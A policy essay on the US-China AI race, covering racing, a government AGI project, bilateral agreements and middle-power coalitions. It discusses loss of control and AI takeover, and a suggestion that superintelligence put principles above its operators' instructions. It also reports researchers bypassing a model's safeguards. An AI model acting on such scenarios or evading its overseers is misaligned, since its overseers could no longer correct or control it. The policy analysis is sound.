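The Trump administration has so far relied on private competition. Companies decide what to build, while the government clears obstacles and helps them sell abroad. *Triple Risk* quotes the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the Race". A Cipher Brief opinion article that opposes the plan describes its approach as maximum acceleration combined with denying China chips and technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta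 expressed a similar view to the administration's in August 2026, when he stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

President Trump restated the position in September 2026, after Amodei called for pacing. He wrote that the United States was leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so". The New York Times reported his view that a smart president is all the country needs to rein in AI. He therefore rejects a slowdown, but he does not say what the winner would do with its victory. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants to use the lead to make AI safe and then strike a bargain with China.

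The two approaches would also lead to different policies. A government project would keep its best models secret, while private companies want to sell theirs around the world. Aschenbrenner would withhold chips from China, but the administration has loosened chip controls several times. Private competition lets several companies try different methods, so the country could keep its lead even if one firm made a mistake. A single project could pool researchers and chips, and could pause without losing ground to an American competitor.

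Such a project would be hard to build securely. Spies obtained secrets even from the original Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that components from existing supply chains could bring Chinese "trojan horses" into the most sensitive data centres. Companies make and package most AI chips in Taiwan, and moving that work to the United States would take years. Katzke and Futerman add that strict isolation and surveillance could put off talented researchers, and that a centralised project would be easier to cripple with a single attack.

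*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions the comparison with the atomic bomb. It considers which step in building AGI would be hard for China to reproduce, and rules out the software around a model because a few engineers can write it in months. If the hard step is making advanced chips, Washington could guard it with export controls and leave the laboratories in private hands. Events have so far given Aschenbrenner's forecasts limited support. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

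### Allies as suppliers and customers

The main American grouping for AI is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) names Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, as its architect. Helberg also sat on the commission that proposed the Manhattan Project-like programme.

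The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and 25 countries had signed its declaration by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Taiwan attended the launch only as a guest, along with the European Union and Canada, as NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports. Two monarchies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, were the eighth and ninth signatories (Hudson Institute, 2026), so members don't have to be democracies.

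The Pax Silica declaration calls for joint investment, protection of sensitive technologies and less dependence on suppliers that might use their position for coercion, according to Evertiq's *US launches Pax Silica initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). It also covers "non-market practices", a term that Western officials often use for Chinese subsidies, but it is not legally binding. Members gain access to shared investments and, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, "concierge" help with buying American AI. But foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia that the United States is assembling to export complete packages of AI technology, so an ally can supply parts and buy the finished system, but its firms have little share in selling it.

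In June 2026 the United States introduced a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries had signed by August. ITIF says the statement covers wider access to AI, faster deployment and better digital infrastructure. The signatories declare a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States, but The Business Times' *‘Can’t have it both ways’*, which carries a Reuters report, calls their agreement symbolic.

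A month later Xi Jinping launched the rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which promotes Chinese open-weight models. These models appeal to governments that fear depending on American companies, although Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation.

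The State Department then drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories to choose. The draft, which Reuters reviewed, says signing the Pax Silica declaration is incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It doesn't name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether officials would change it first. At the launch, the department had said Pax Silica was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*.

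Washington drafted the rule and planned to announce it to the other members, whereas a coalition that shared decisions would have agreed on it together. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some Indian commentators see Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The United States controls so much of that supply chain that it can put pressure on members even without a binding treaty.

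Aschenbrenner's proposed alliance would give its closest members more power. His model is the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their atomic research and promised not to use the bomb against other countries without each other's consent. This gave Britain a veto, which none of the Pax Silica commitments described here gives an ally. But the arrangement was short-lived, because Congress restricted the sharing of atomic secrets in 1946. An ally that gave up its own AI programme for a promise from Washington would run a similar risk.

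### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman assume, as advocates of racing do, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments foresee this and care most about their own survival. They argue that under these assumptions a race is extremely dangerous even for the country that is ahead.

The first danger is that China attacks the American project before it is finished. China might hope that the United States would not start a nuclear war over a limited strike. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

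They consider three ways the United States might avoid this and think all of them would fail. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and Washington would have no reason to race either. The United States might try to hide its project, but the construction and electricity use would reveal it. China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Better protection against spies doesn't solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep pace by stealing American research.

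The United States could avoid war and still lose control of the AI system it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is both more likely and more harmful if, as assumed, the system would provide a decisive advantage. The extremely fast improvement that such an advantage requires would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail. Even if the system stayed under control, the people in charge of it could use it against their own country.

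### Whether the argument holds

One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples favours racing. In it, the United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If the two outcomes would be equally disastrous, a government concerned only with its own survival should build.

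Their other two dangers can reverse the result. Suppose the project also has a 10 per cent chance of provoking a disastrous war and a 10 per cent chance of ending American democracy, and that the three risks are independent. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so racing carries about a 27 per cent chance of disaster and holding back is safer. But if there is a 40 per cent chance that China would build superintelligence after the United States held back, racing is safer again.

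These figures are invented, but they show what each side needs to prove. Katzke and Futerman have a strong argument that both countries would be better off if neither raced. Their argument for the United States holding back alone is weaker, and they don't recommend it. Their case depends on an agreement that makes China unlikely to build in secret. To justify racing, supporters of primacy have to show both that a Chinese victory would be terrible and that it is more likely than the disasters racing might cause, including racing and losing.

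Supporters can also argue that Washington has reason to race even if China does not yet recognize AI's importance. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Beijing had not yet made a serious effort but would once AI became more impressive, which might be a reason for a government to start early. But he also expected American progress to help prompt that effort, so racing would shorten the period in which the United States had no serious rival.

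The risk of war may also be lower than Katzke and Futerman suggest. *Triple Risk*, which argues against a race, points out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. They would also hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But they might risk an attack if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, just as American leaders risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

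Aschenbrenner himself thinks the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous" and that there is a real chance of a world war. He hopes that offering China a deal once the United States is clearly winning would prevent a last-ditch attack. But by then China would be about to lose its nuclear deterrent and could not enforce an American promise of non-interference. It would have more reason to trust an agreement made earlier, while it could still retaliate if Washington broke its word.

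The Trump administration has a simpler reply, because its policy doesn't depend on a sudden leap to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can keep a general technological advantage without entering the race they warn about. More data centres, exports and military software would be worth having even if China stayed close behind. Such a policy gives China much less reason to attack than a race to superintelligence would.

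But if progress is gradual, it is hard to argue that whoever wins AI wins everything. The Cipher Brief article argues that spreading AI matters more than being first, and notes that the American military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model. If certification is the bottleneck, a safety rule that delays a new model by two months does little harm to national security.

Supporters could take the middle position that a lead might bring a large but temporary advantage, for instance in cyberattacks, without threatening China's survival. That would justify spending heavily to stay ahead and protecting the best models from theft, but not accepting a serious risk of losing control of AI, because the United States could recover from a temporary disadvantage.

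### Control of the winner

Aschenbrenner is as worried about American companies as he is about foreign dictators. He thinks the head of a private laboratory with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and might not need employees' help because AI would be doing most of their work. A rogue employee could also misuse the system, since laboratories have weak internal controls. Kumari reports that Sam Altman, who runs one of these companies, has named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two main risks of AI.

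Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for a government project is that it would put AI under public control, as democracies have long done with their most powerful weapons. He trusts courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders more than the boards of technology companies. He would also require the Senate to confirm the project's main officials. Congress and the vice-president were not told about the original Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner doesn't want to repeat that.

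His account of dictatorship undermines this remedy. Like Amodei, he warns that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would no longer depend on human obedience. An American president with the same machines would likewise not need generals who might refuse an illegal order. Courts could still rule against the president, but they would need someone willing and able to enforce the ruling.

Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to defend. The few people who controlled it, whether they ran a company, a government project or part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. They suggest that a superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a good soldier does. Someone would have to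 choose those principles and check that the system followed them, and a secret project moving as fast as it could would leave the public little chance to take part. They also doubt that any institution could restrain so much power.

Private competition offers some protection because several companies with similar models can check one another. That protection disappears if one of them gains the decisive lead that the race is supposed to produce. A government project would remove it from the start by merging the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that Washington takes direct control and proposes seven safeguards.

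Supporters of primacy can reply that a Chinese victory would give the same power to a party that already governs without free elections or independent courts. The United States at least starts with both, and Katzke and Futerman agree that an American-led world would be preferable if the country stayed democratic. But judges and members of Congress would have to be able to inspect the AI system and stop the project while it was still being built, because once it was finished they might need permission from the people they were supposed to oversee.

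## The case for an agreement between the United States and China

Supporters of an agreement want the United States and China to limit the race together before either has won it. They argue that an AI system nobody can control would threaten both countries, whichever built it, and that racing makes such a system more likely. They start with these two governments because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. Their proposals range from a promise to report accidents to a ban that could last for decades.

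### What the two governments could limit

Under a system of incident warnings, each government would tell the other about serious AI accidents so that neither mistook one for an attack. This would not limit AI development. The Trump administration supports such a system, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expects the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Institute for Progress would go further and have them draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth. A shared testing standard alone would still let companies develop AI as fast as they liked, provided their models passed.

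The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, supports pacing, which would slow frontier AI development. In September, Amodei made coordination with authoritarian governments the last of his three steps. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains a much more detailed plan, called Plan A. Its six authors, who include Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, present it as a recommendation, not a forecast. The nonprofit is known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

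The *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The two countries first declare all their computing infrastructure, and the whole world pauses new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule called "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to disclose their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. The plan gives two main reasons for this rule. Governments and companies would make better decisions if they could see the research, and they would find it harder to abuse their power.

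The companies would still keep their trained parameters secret. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that terrorists could easily remove the safeguards from a published model, and a secret project could use one to build superintelligence. According to the plan, the step from AI that outperforms the best human experts to superintelligence might take only two months without limits.

Plan A also includes a safeguard in case the deal fails. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build in Mongolia, where the rival could most easily seize them. If the deal ended, each owner would destroy its chips to keep the other from taking them, so neither could race ahead with the new hardware. Larsen accepts that if the safeguard failed, the extra data centres would make a new race faster than the old one.

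A moratorium would stop development short of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute called for one in its 2025 superintelligence statement, which tens of thousands of people signed. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the danger of losing control of AI, has drafted the text of such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes forbidding any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is strict enough to rule out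 training runs like those for DeepSeek's R1, which took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about five times as much. People could continue to use existing models.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The United States and China would form an executive council to run the agreement and could admit other powerful states later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose some benefits of AI and the United States would lose its lead. They accept these losses because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable and expect research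 on controlling superintelligence to take a long time, perhaps decades.

Plan A calls a full stop "Plan S" and treats it with some sympathy. Its main objection is that the stop wouldn't last. It notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons fell apart after thirty years, and says that even a well-run Plan S might collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. It prefers to use the time under a deal to study stronger models. Plan S is the better choice for someone who expects the deal to hold, or who thinks that building stronger models early would add more danger than knowledge. Plan A says the best version of Plan S would be temporary, with development resuming after several years of planning, so the two plans may differ mainly in the length of the pause.

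Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right course, even though the audience would probably not listen. He and his co-authors are uncertain about Plan A, but think it would probably prevent a loss of control if governments carried it out well.

### Whether racing serves either country's interest

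In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the philosophical case for cooperation. They grant, as supporters of a race believe, that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or likely to. They also judge each country's choice by its own interests rather than humanity's.

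Their first objection is that a race could cause several independent catastrophes. AI could take over, a small group could use obedient AI to dominate the world, or a country that feared defeat could start a preventive war. Repeated disruptions could also wear society down until it collapsed, or people could gradually hand over power to AI systems because doing so gave each firm or government an advantage. Alignment would prevent only an AI takeover. Preventing the others would require laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take longer than a race allows.

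Racing also undermines the technical work meant to make AI safe. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives. Testing for dangerous abilities is also of little use if competition keeps a company from stopping when it finds one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question how much the winner would gain. A system advanced enough to dominate today's AI might not dominate a rival system only slightly behind it. The rival country could also steal the leading model or attack its data centre. If AI improved itself quickly enough to create a huge lead, its makers would be more likely to lose control of it, and then no country would have the advantage.

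They express the argument in four decision matrices, each revising the one before. The table combines all four. Both countries face the same payoffs, and higher numbers are better.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
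| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a stag hunt. In the third row, racing is still the safer choice. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether it races or not, but if the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Holding back becomes attractive only in the last row, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of joint restraint because cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and perhaps the risk of war. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its rival will too. They ask readers to rely on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact figures.

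The argument depends most on a premise missing from the matrices. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that holds back makes its rival much less likely to race. Suppose the third row is correct, and China has a 60 per cent chance of holding back if the United States does but only a 10 per cent chance if the United States races. Holding back is then worth 1.8 to the United States and racing is worth 1.2. If the chance is 60 per cent whatever the United States does, holding back is still worth 1.8, but racing is worth 2.2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

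They give two reasons for the premise: a country that races convinces its rival that it must race too, and a country that holds back can still influence the other through threats or offers of cooperation. They also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. These conditions are some evidence that a race was avoidable, but they don't show that China would slow down if the United States did, which Washington has never tested.

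### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and in Washington on 24 September. After the second meeting, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. The next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

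Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. He notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each government would have to tell the other. It is unclear whether an incident like the one at Hugging Face would qualify.

Bessent described the administration's aims on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the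 technology. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. He did not announce a common test or say that either government would block a model that failed one.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", Rediff (2026) reported. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a more general account of Xi's remarks, saying he wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

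No written statement released after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA. The public therefore has only Bessent's description of it. The first half of his statement covers every military decision, but the second covers only major actions, and he did not define "major". An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds might also count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines. He said China's military wants to use AI to act faster than its opponents, which would increase that pressure.

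A written American account describes the dialogue and the incident channel, but the understanding about military decisions is unwritten. Neither government has agreed to slow AI development or cap the computing power used to train a model. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that "we have to watch it". Bessent said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

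Officials expect Trump and Xi to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States had cut back the agenda and that sources saw the summit largely as a setting for that meeting. Neither government has announced that it will discuss limits on AI there.

### Why Beijing rejected the September proposal

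China's foreign ministry responded two days after Amodei published his call for pacing. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*, 2026). He said all parties should work together instead.

Chinese officials and state media objected mainly to the chip restrictions that came with the proposal, which the Global Times called containment. In a separate dispute that week over distillation, China's commerce ministry responded to American security agencies' accusation that Chinese developers had maliciously copied American models. The ministry said that many AI companies used distillation and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

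Beijing also has a different idea of how AI should develop. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian article based partly on a Bloomberg report, says Chinese officials favour open and inclusive international arrangements that benefit everyone and warned other countries not to use safety as an excuse for trade barriers. At home, the government wants AI to raise industrial productivity and supports companies such as Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, so a general slowdown would conflict with its economic plans.

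China's leaders don't dismiss the dangers, however. The head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and Chinese companies must already follow strict rules on content and security. But Vesti.bg reports that Beijing treats regulation at home and competition abroad as separate matters and is reluctant to accept outside limits on development.

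Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to chips. The two countries could still exchange safety tests. It would be harder to persuade China to accept a cap on training, because a country that is behind and short of chips could see the cap as a way to keep it behind. In September, though, Beijing was responding to an American executive who wanted to preserve his country's lead. Nobody knows how it would respond to an official American offer to bind both countries equally, because Washington hasn't made one.

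### A deal that binds only the side that keeps it

The main objection to an agreement is that a dishonest side would continue while the honest side stopped. Aschenbrenner made this argument in his comparison to nuclear disarmament. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China signed a moratorium and secretly broke it, the United States would be in much the same position but would not know it was losing its lead.

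Supporters reply that they don't expect either government to trust the other. Plan A requires that each be able to check for itself that the other has slowed down. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so the two governments could trace them and audit each other's licensed data centres, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains.

They also argue that a secret project would be no worse than the present, when companies already do much of their frontier research in secret. A project that had to hide would probably also have fewer chips than one that operated openly. This is a good answer for someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, because even an imperfect agreement would slow the most dangerous work. It is less convincing to someone who mainly fears Chinese dominance, because an agreement that slowed China by half and stopped the United States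 completely would strengthen China's position relative to the United States.

How much a cheat could gain depends on what the agreement limits. If China failed to report an accident through the incident channel, the United States would be no worse off than without the channel. If one side withheld its testing methods, the other could withhold its own. Under a pacing agreement, a cheat might gain some months. A cheat could gain the most under a moratorium, because the honest side stands still for as long as the cheating goes undetected. Plan A objects that a long halt would give a secret project more time to succeed. Under its own proposal, the honest side could keep building better models, although the algorithms that side publishes would also help a cheat.

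Countries outside the agreement could undermine it, as could cheating by the two signatories. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China kept their promises but other countries were free to continue, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every state to join, and would offer access to AI infrastructure to encourage this and impose economic sanctions on states that refuse.

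### Negotiating now or from a larger lead

Amodei wants to keep extending the American lead because it should make Beijing more willing to accept limits. Plan A partly supports this view. In its scenario, the United States is well ahead of China in both capability and computing power by 2029, and China accepts the deal because falling further behind would become more frightening as AI improved. China would have less reason to sign if it expected to win.

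But a larger lead would also give the United States more to lose. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most likely to attract Beijing are also most likely to put off Washington. If the agreement preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. He thinks a shared fear of disaster doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits or who benefits after the slowdown.

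Scher and colleagues would rather not delay an agreement. They warn that AI could begin to improve itself rapidly, chips could spread to more places, and more suppliers could learn to make them, each of which would make an agreement harder to monitor. In a MIRI talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher argued that racing ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

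Anthropic's own dates add to the difficulty. The company hopes the United States will have a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, but in January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away. If he was right, the systems an agreement was meant to limit could arrive before the United States has that lead. If powerful AI takes until the 2030s, the United States has more time to build its lead, but China also has more time to make its own chips.

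A larger lead would not necessarily make American leaders want an agreement either. Plan A simply assumes that the United States acts in its own best interests and the world's, and it predicts strong opposition to the deal from the leading AI companies. One commenter on its announcement thought a government that believed in the danger would probably take over the companies before signing anything with China.

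Neither country has to give up its lead to share incident warnings or testing methods. Bessent and his Chinese counterparts could decide which incidents to report while their governments still disagreed about other issues. The United States has so far stayed out of talks on limiting development because it wants to keep the lead that is supposed to persuade China to join them. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

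## Joint projects and coalitions of middle powers

A deal between the United States and China would still leave other countries dependent on American or Chinese AI, under limits they had no part in negotiating. Some governments and researchers therefore want middle powers to act together. These are countries such as Japan, Germany, Canada and South Korea, which have substantial technical, industrial or diplomatic strengths but can't match the United States or China on their own.

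Supporters of middle-power coalitions often mix three aims: building a frontier model jointly, combining the countries' purchasing power and hold on parts of the chip supply chain to force better terms from the leaders, and pressing American and Chinese developers to accept limits. These aims differ greatly in cost. They can also conflict, because a coalition racing to the frontier is badly placed to ask others to slow down.

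### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the security concern in detail. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off all its customers from both versions. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular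 frontier model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were right, the order kept allies from using an American model because of an ability they could get from a Chinese one.

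On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to bring the controls back. OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch".

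Good relations with Washington did not protect anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). But the interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. It also hurt American customers, which probably gave Washington a reason to end it quickly. If Anthropic finds a way to check customers' nationality, a future order could spare Americans and last much longer. Allies can reasonably use American models for office work if they have a second supplier. Depending on an American model to defend a power grid would be riskier, because that defense can't lapse for three weeks.

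### The Blueprint for a joint frontier project

The fullest plan for a joint project, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), appeared seven months before the suspension. It argues that a group of "bridge powers" can build frontier models together, and must do so to protect their sovereignty, economies and security. Its 29 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, work mostly in Europe and Canada.

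Advocates of joint projects among middle powers think a country without its own frontier AI has two bad options. If it buys American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government can exploit its data, worsen the terms or cut it off. If it avoids them, its economy and armed forces may fall behind. Open-weight models only partly solve this problem, because licences can forbid military use and security agencies will probably press developers not to publish the most capable models. A country that builds its own model alone pays the whole cost and still ends up behind.

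Abecassis and colleagues define a bridge power as a country with significant talent, data and computing but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone. They name no members. In their joint project, the founding countries would set the terms, and others could take part more loosely as research partners. Researchers would work together at a few core facilities, and data centres in several countries would share the computing. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive access in proportion. Governments would oversee the project, but appointed managers would run it so members wouldn't have to agree on every decision.

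Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the plan's largest single items but give no total budget. The most expensive training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the most expensive computing cluster would cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They extrapolate from past growth of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times a year for clusters, and warn that this method has significant limitations.

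For computing, the partnership would start with public European machines such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 AI chips. By 2027, it would add five EU "gigafactories", very large data centres with more than 100,000 chips each. It could rent computing at first but should move to machines that its members own and host.

Abecassis and colleagues give several reasons for thinking this could be enough to reach the frontier:

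- The cost of running AI grows with the number of users, but training a model costs the same however many countries share it.
- DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders.
- Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Some might return for good pay and a project with a public purpose.
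- Members could share the cost of data that experts have labelled, which is the most expensive kind.
- The project could bet on new methods that depend less on scale, and could concentrate on reliability, which many industries need before they adopt AI widely.

The figure for researchers is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes people born elsewhere who work in the United States and doesn't show how many of them would move. Qian found that most researchers of Chinese origin stayed at American institutions, which suggests that calling people home is difficult. Abecassis and colleagues point out that even a project that fell short would leave behind trained staff, datasets and data centres, but they concede that only models close to the frontier would free members from the choice between dependence and weakness.

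### CERN, Intelsat and MAGIC

Abecassis and colleagues draw on earlier international projects. They cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a body whose members pay in proportion to their means. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, was more like a business. Its members held shares, and an American company, Comsat, managed it and initially held a majority of the votes.

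The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) has not been created. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in 2023 as the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI.

| Model | Who may join | Who controls the trained model | Must members stop building elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | European states at first, and later some others | CERN publishes its scientific results, so a close copy would publish its models | No |
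| Intelsat | Members of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency | The shareholders, with the largest investors having the most votes | No, but they had to consult Intelsat before starting a rival international system |
| MAGIC | States that sign a global moratorium | The consortium, which shares the benefits among its members | Yes |
| The Blueprint | Bridge powers, on terms that the founders set | The founders decide; the plan assumes licences for illustration | No |

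CERN's openness suits physics better than frontier AI, because a published model can't be withdrawn if it turns out to be dangerous. An Intelsat for AI could attract Washington, since the largest investor would have the most say, but that would bring back the dependence that middle powers want to escape. MAGIC addresses the race most directly but requires both leaders to give up their own projects. The Blueprint can begin without either leader's consent, but it would not limit what they build.

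### Whether the members could afford it

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, estimated that a joint frontier project would require about $500 billion over four years and about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips (*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, 2026, a podcast recorded a week after the suspension began). Ideally, he would include the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. He expects the project would start with only Canada and part of Europe, because the others may prefer their own deals with Washington.

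According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), private investment in AI in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, much of it on AI, will probably exceed $700 billion in 2026, according to the same paper. The table divides each figure by the cost of a middle-power project.

| Project | Cost | US private AI investment, 2025 | Five companies' capital spending, 2026 |
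|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht's joint project | $125 billion a year | 2.3 times as much | 5.6 times as much |
| The EU's gigafactories, public and private money | €30 billion in total (about $35 billion) | 8 times as much | 20 times as much |
| The largest cluster of 2028, as the Blueprint projects it | $20.6 billion in total | 14 times as much | 34 times as much |

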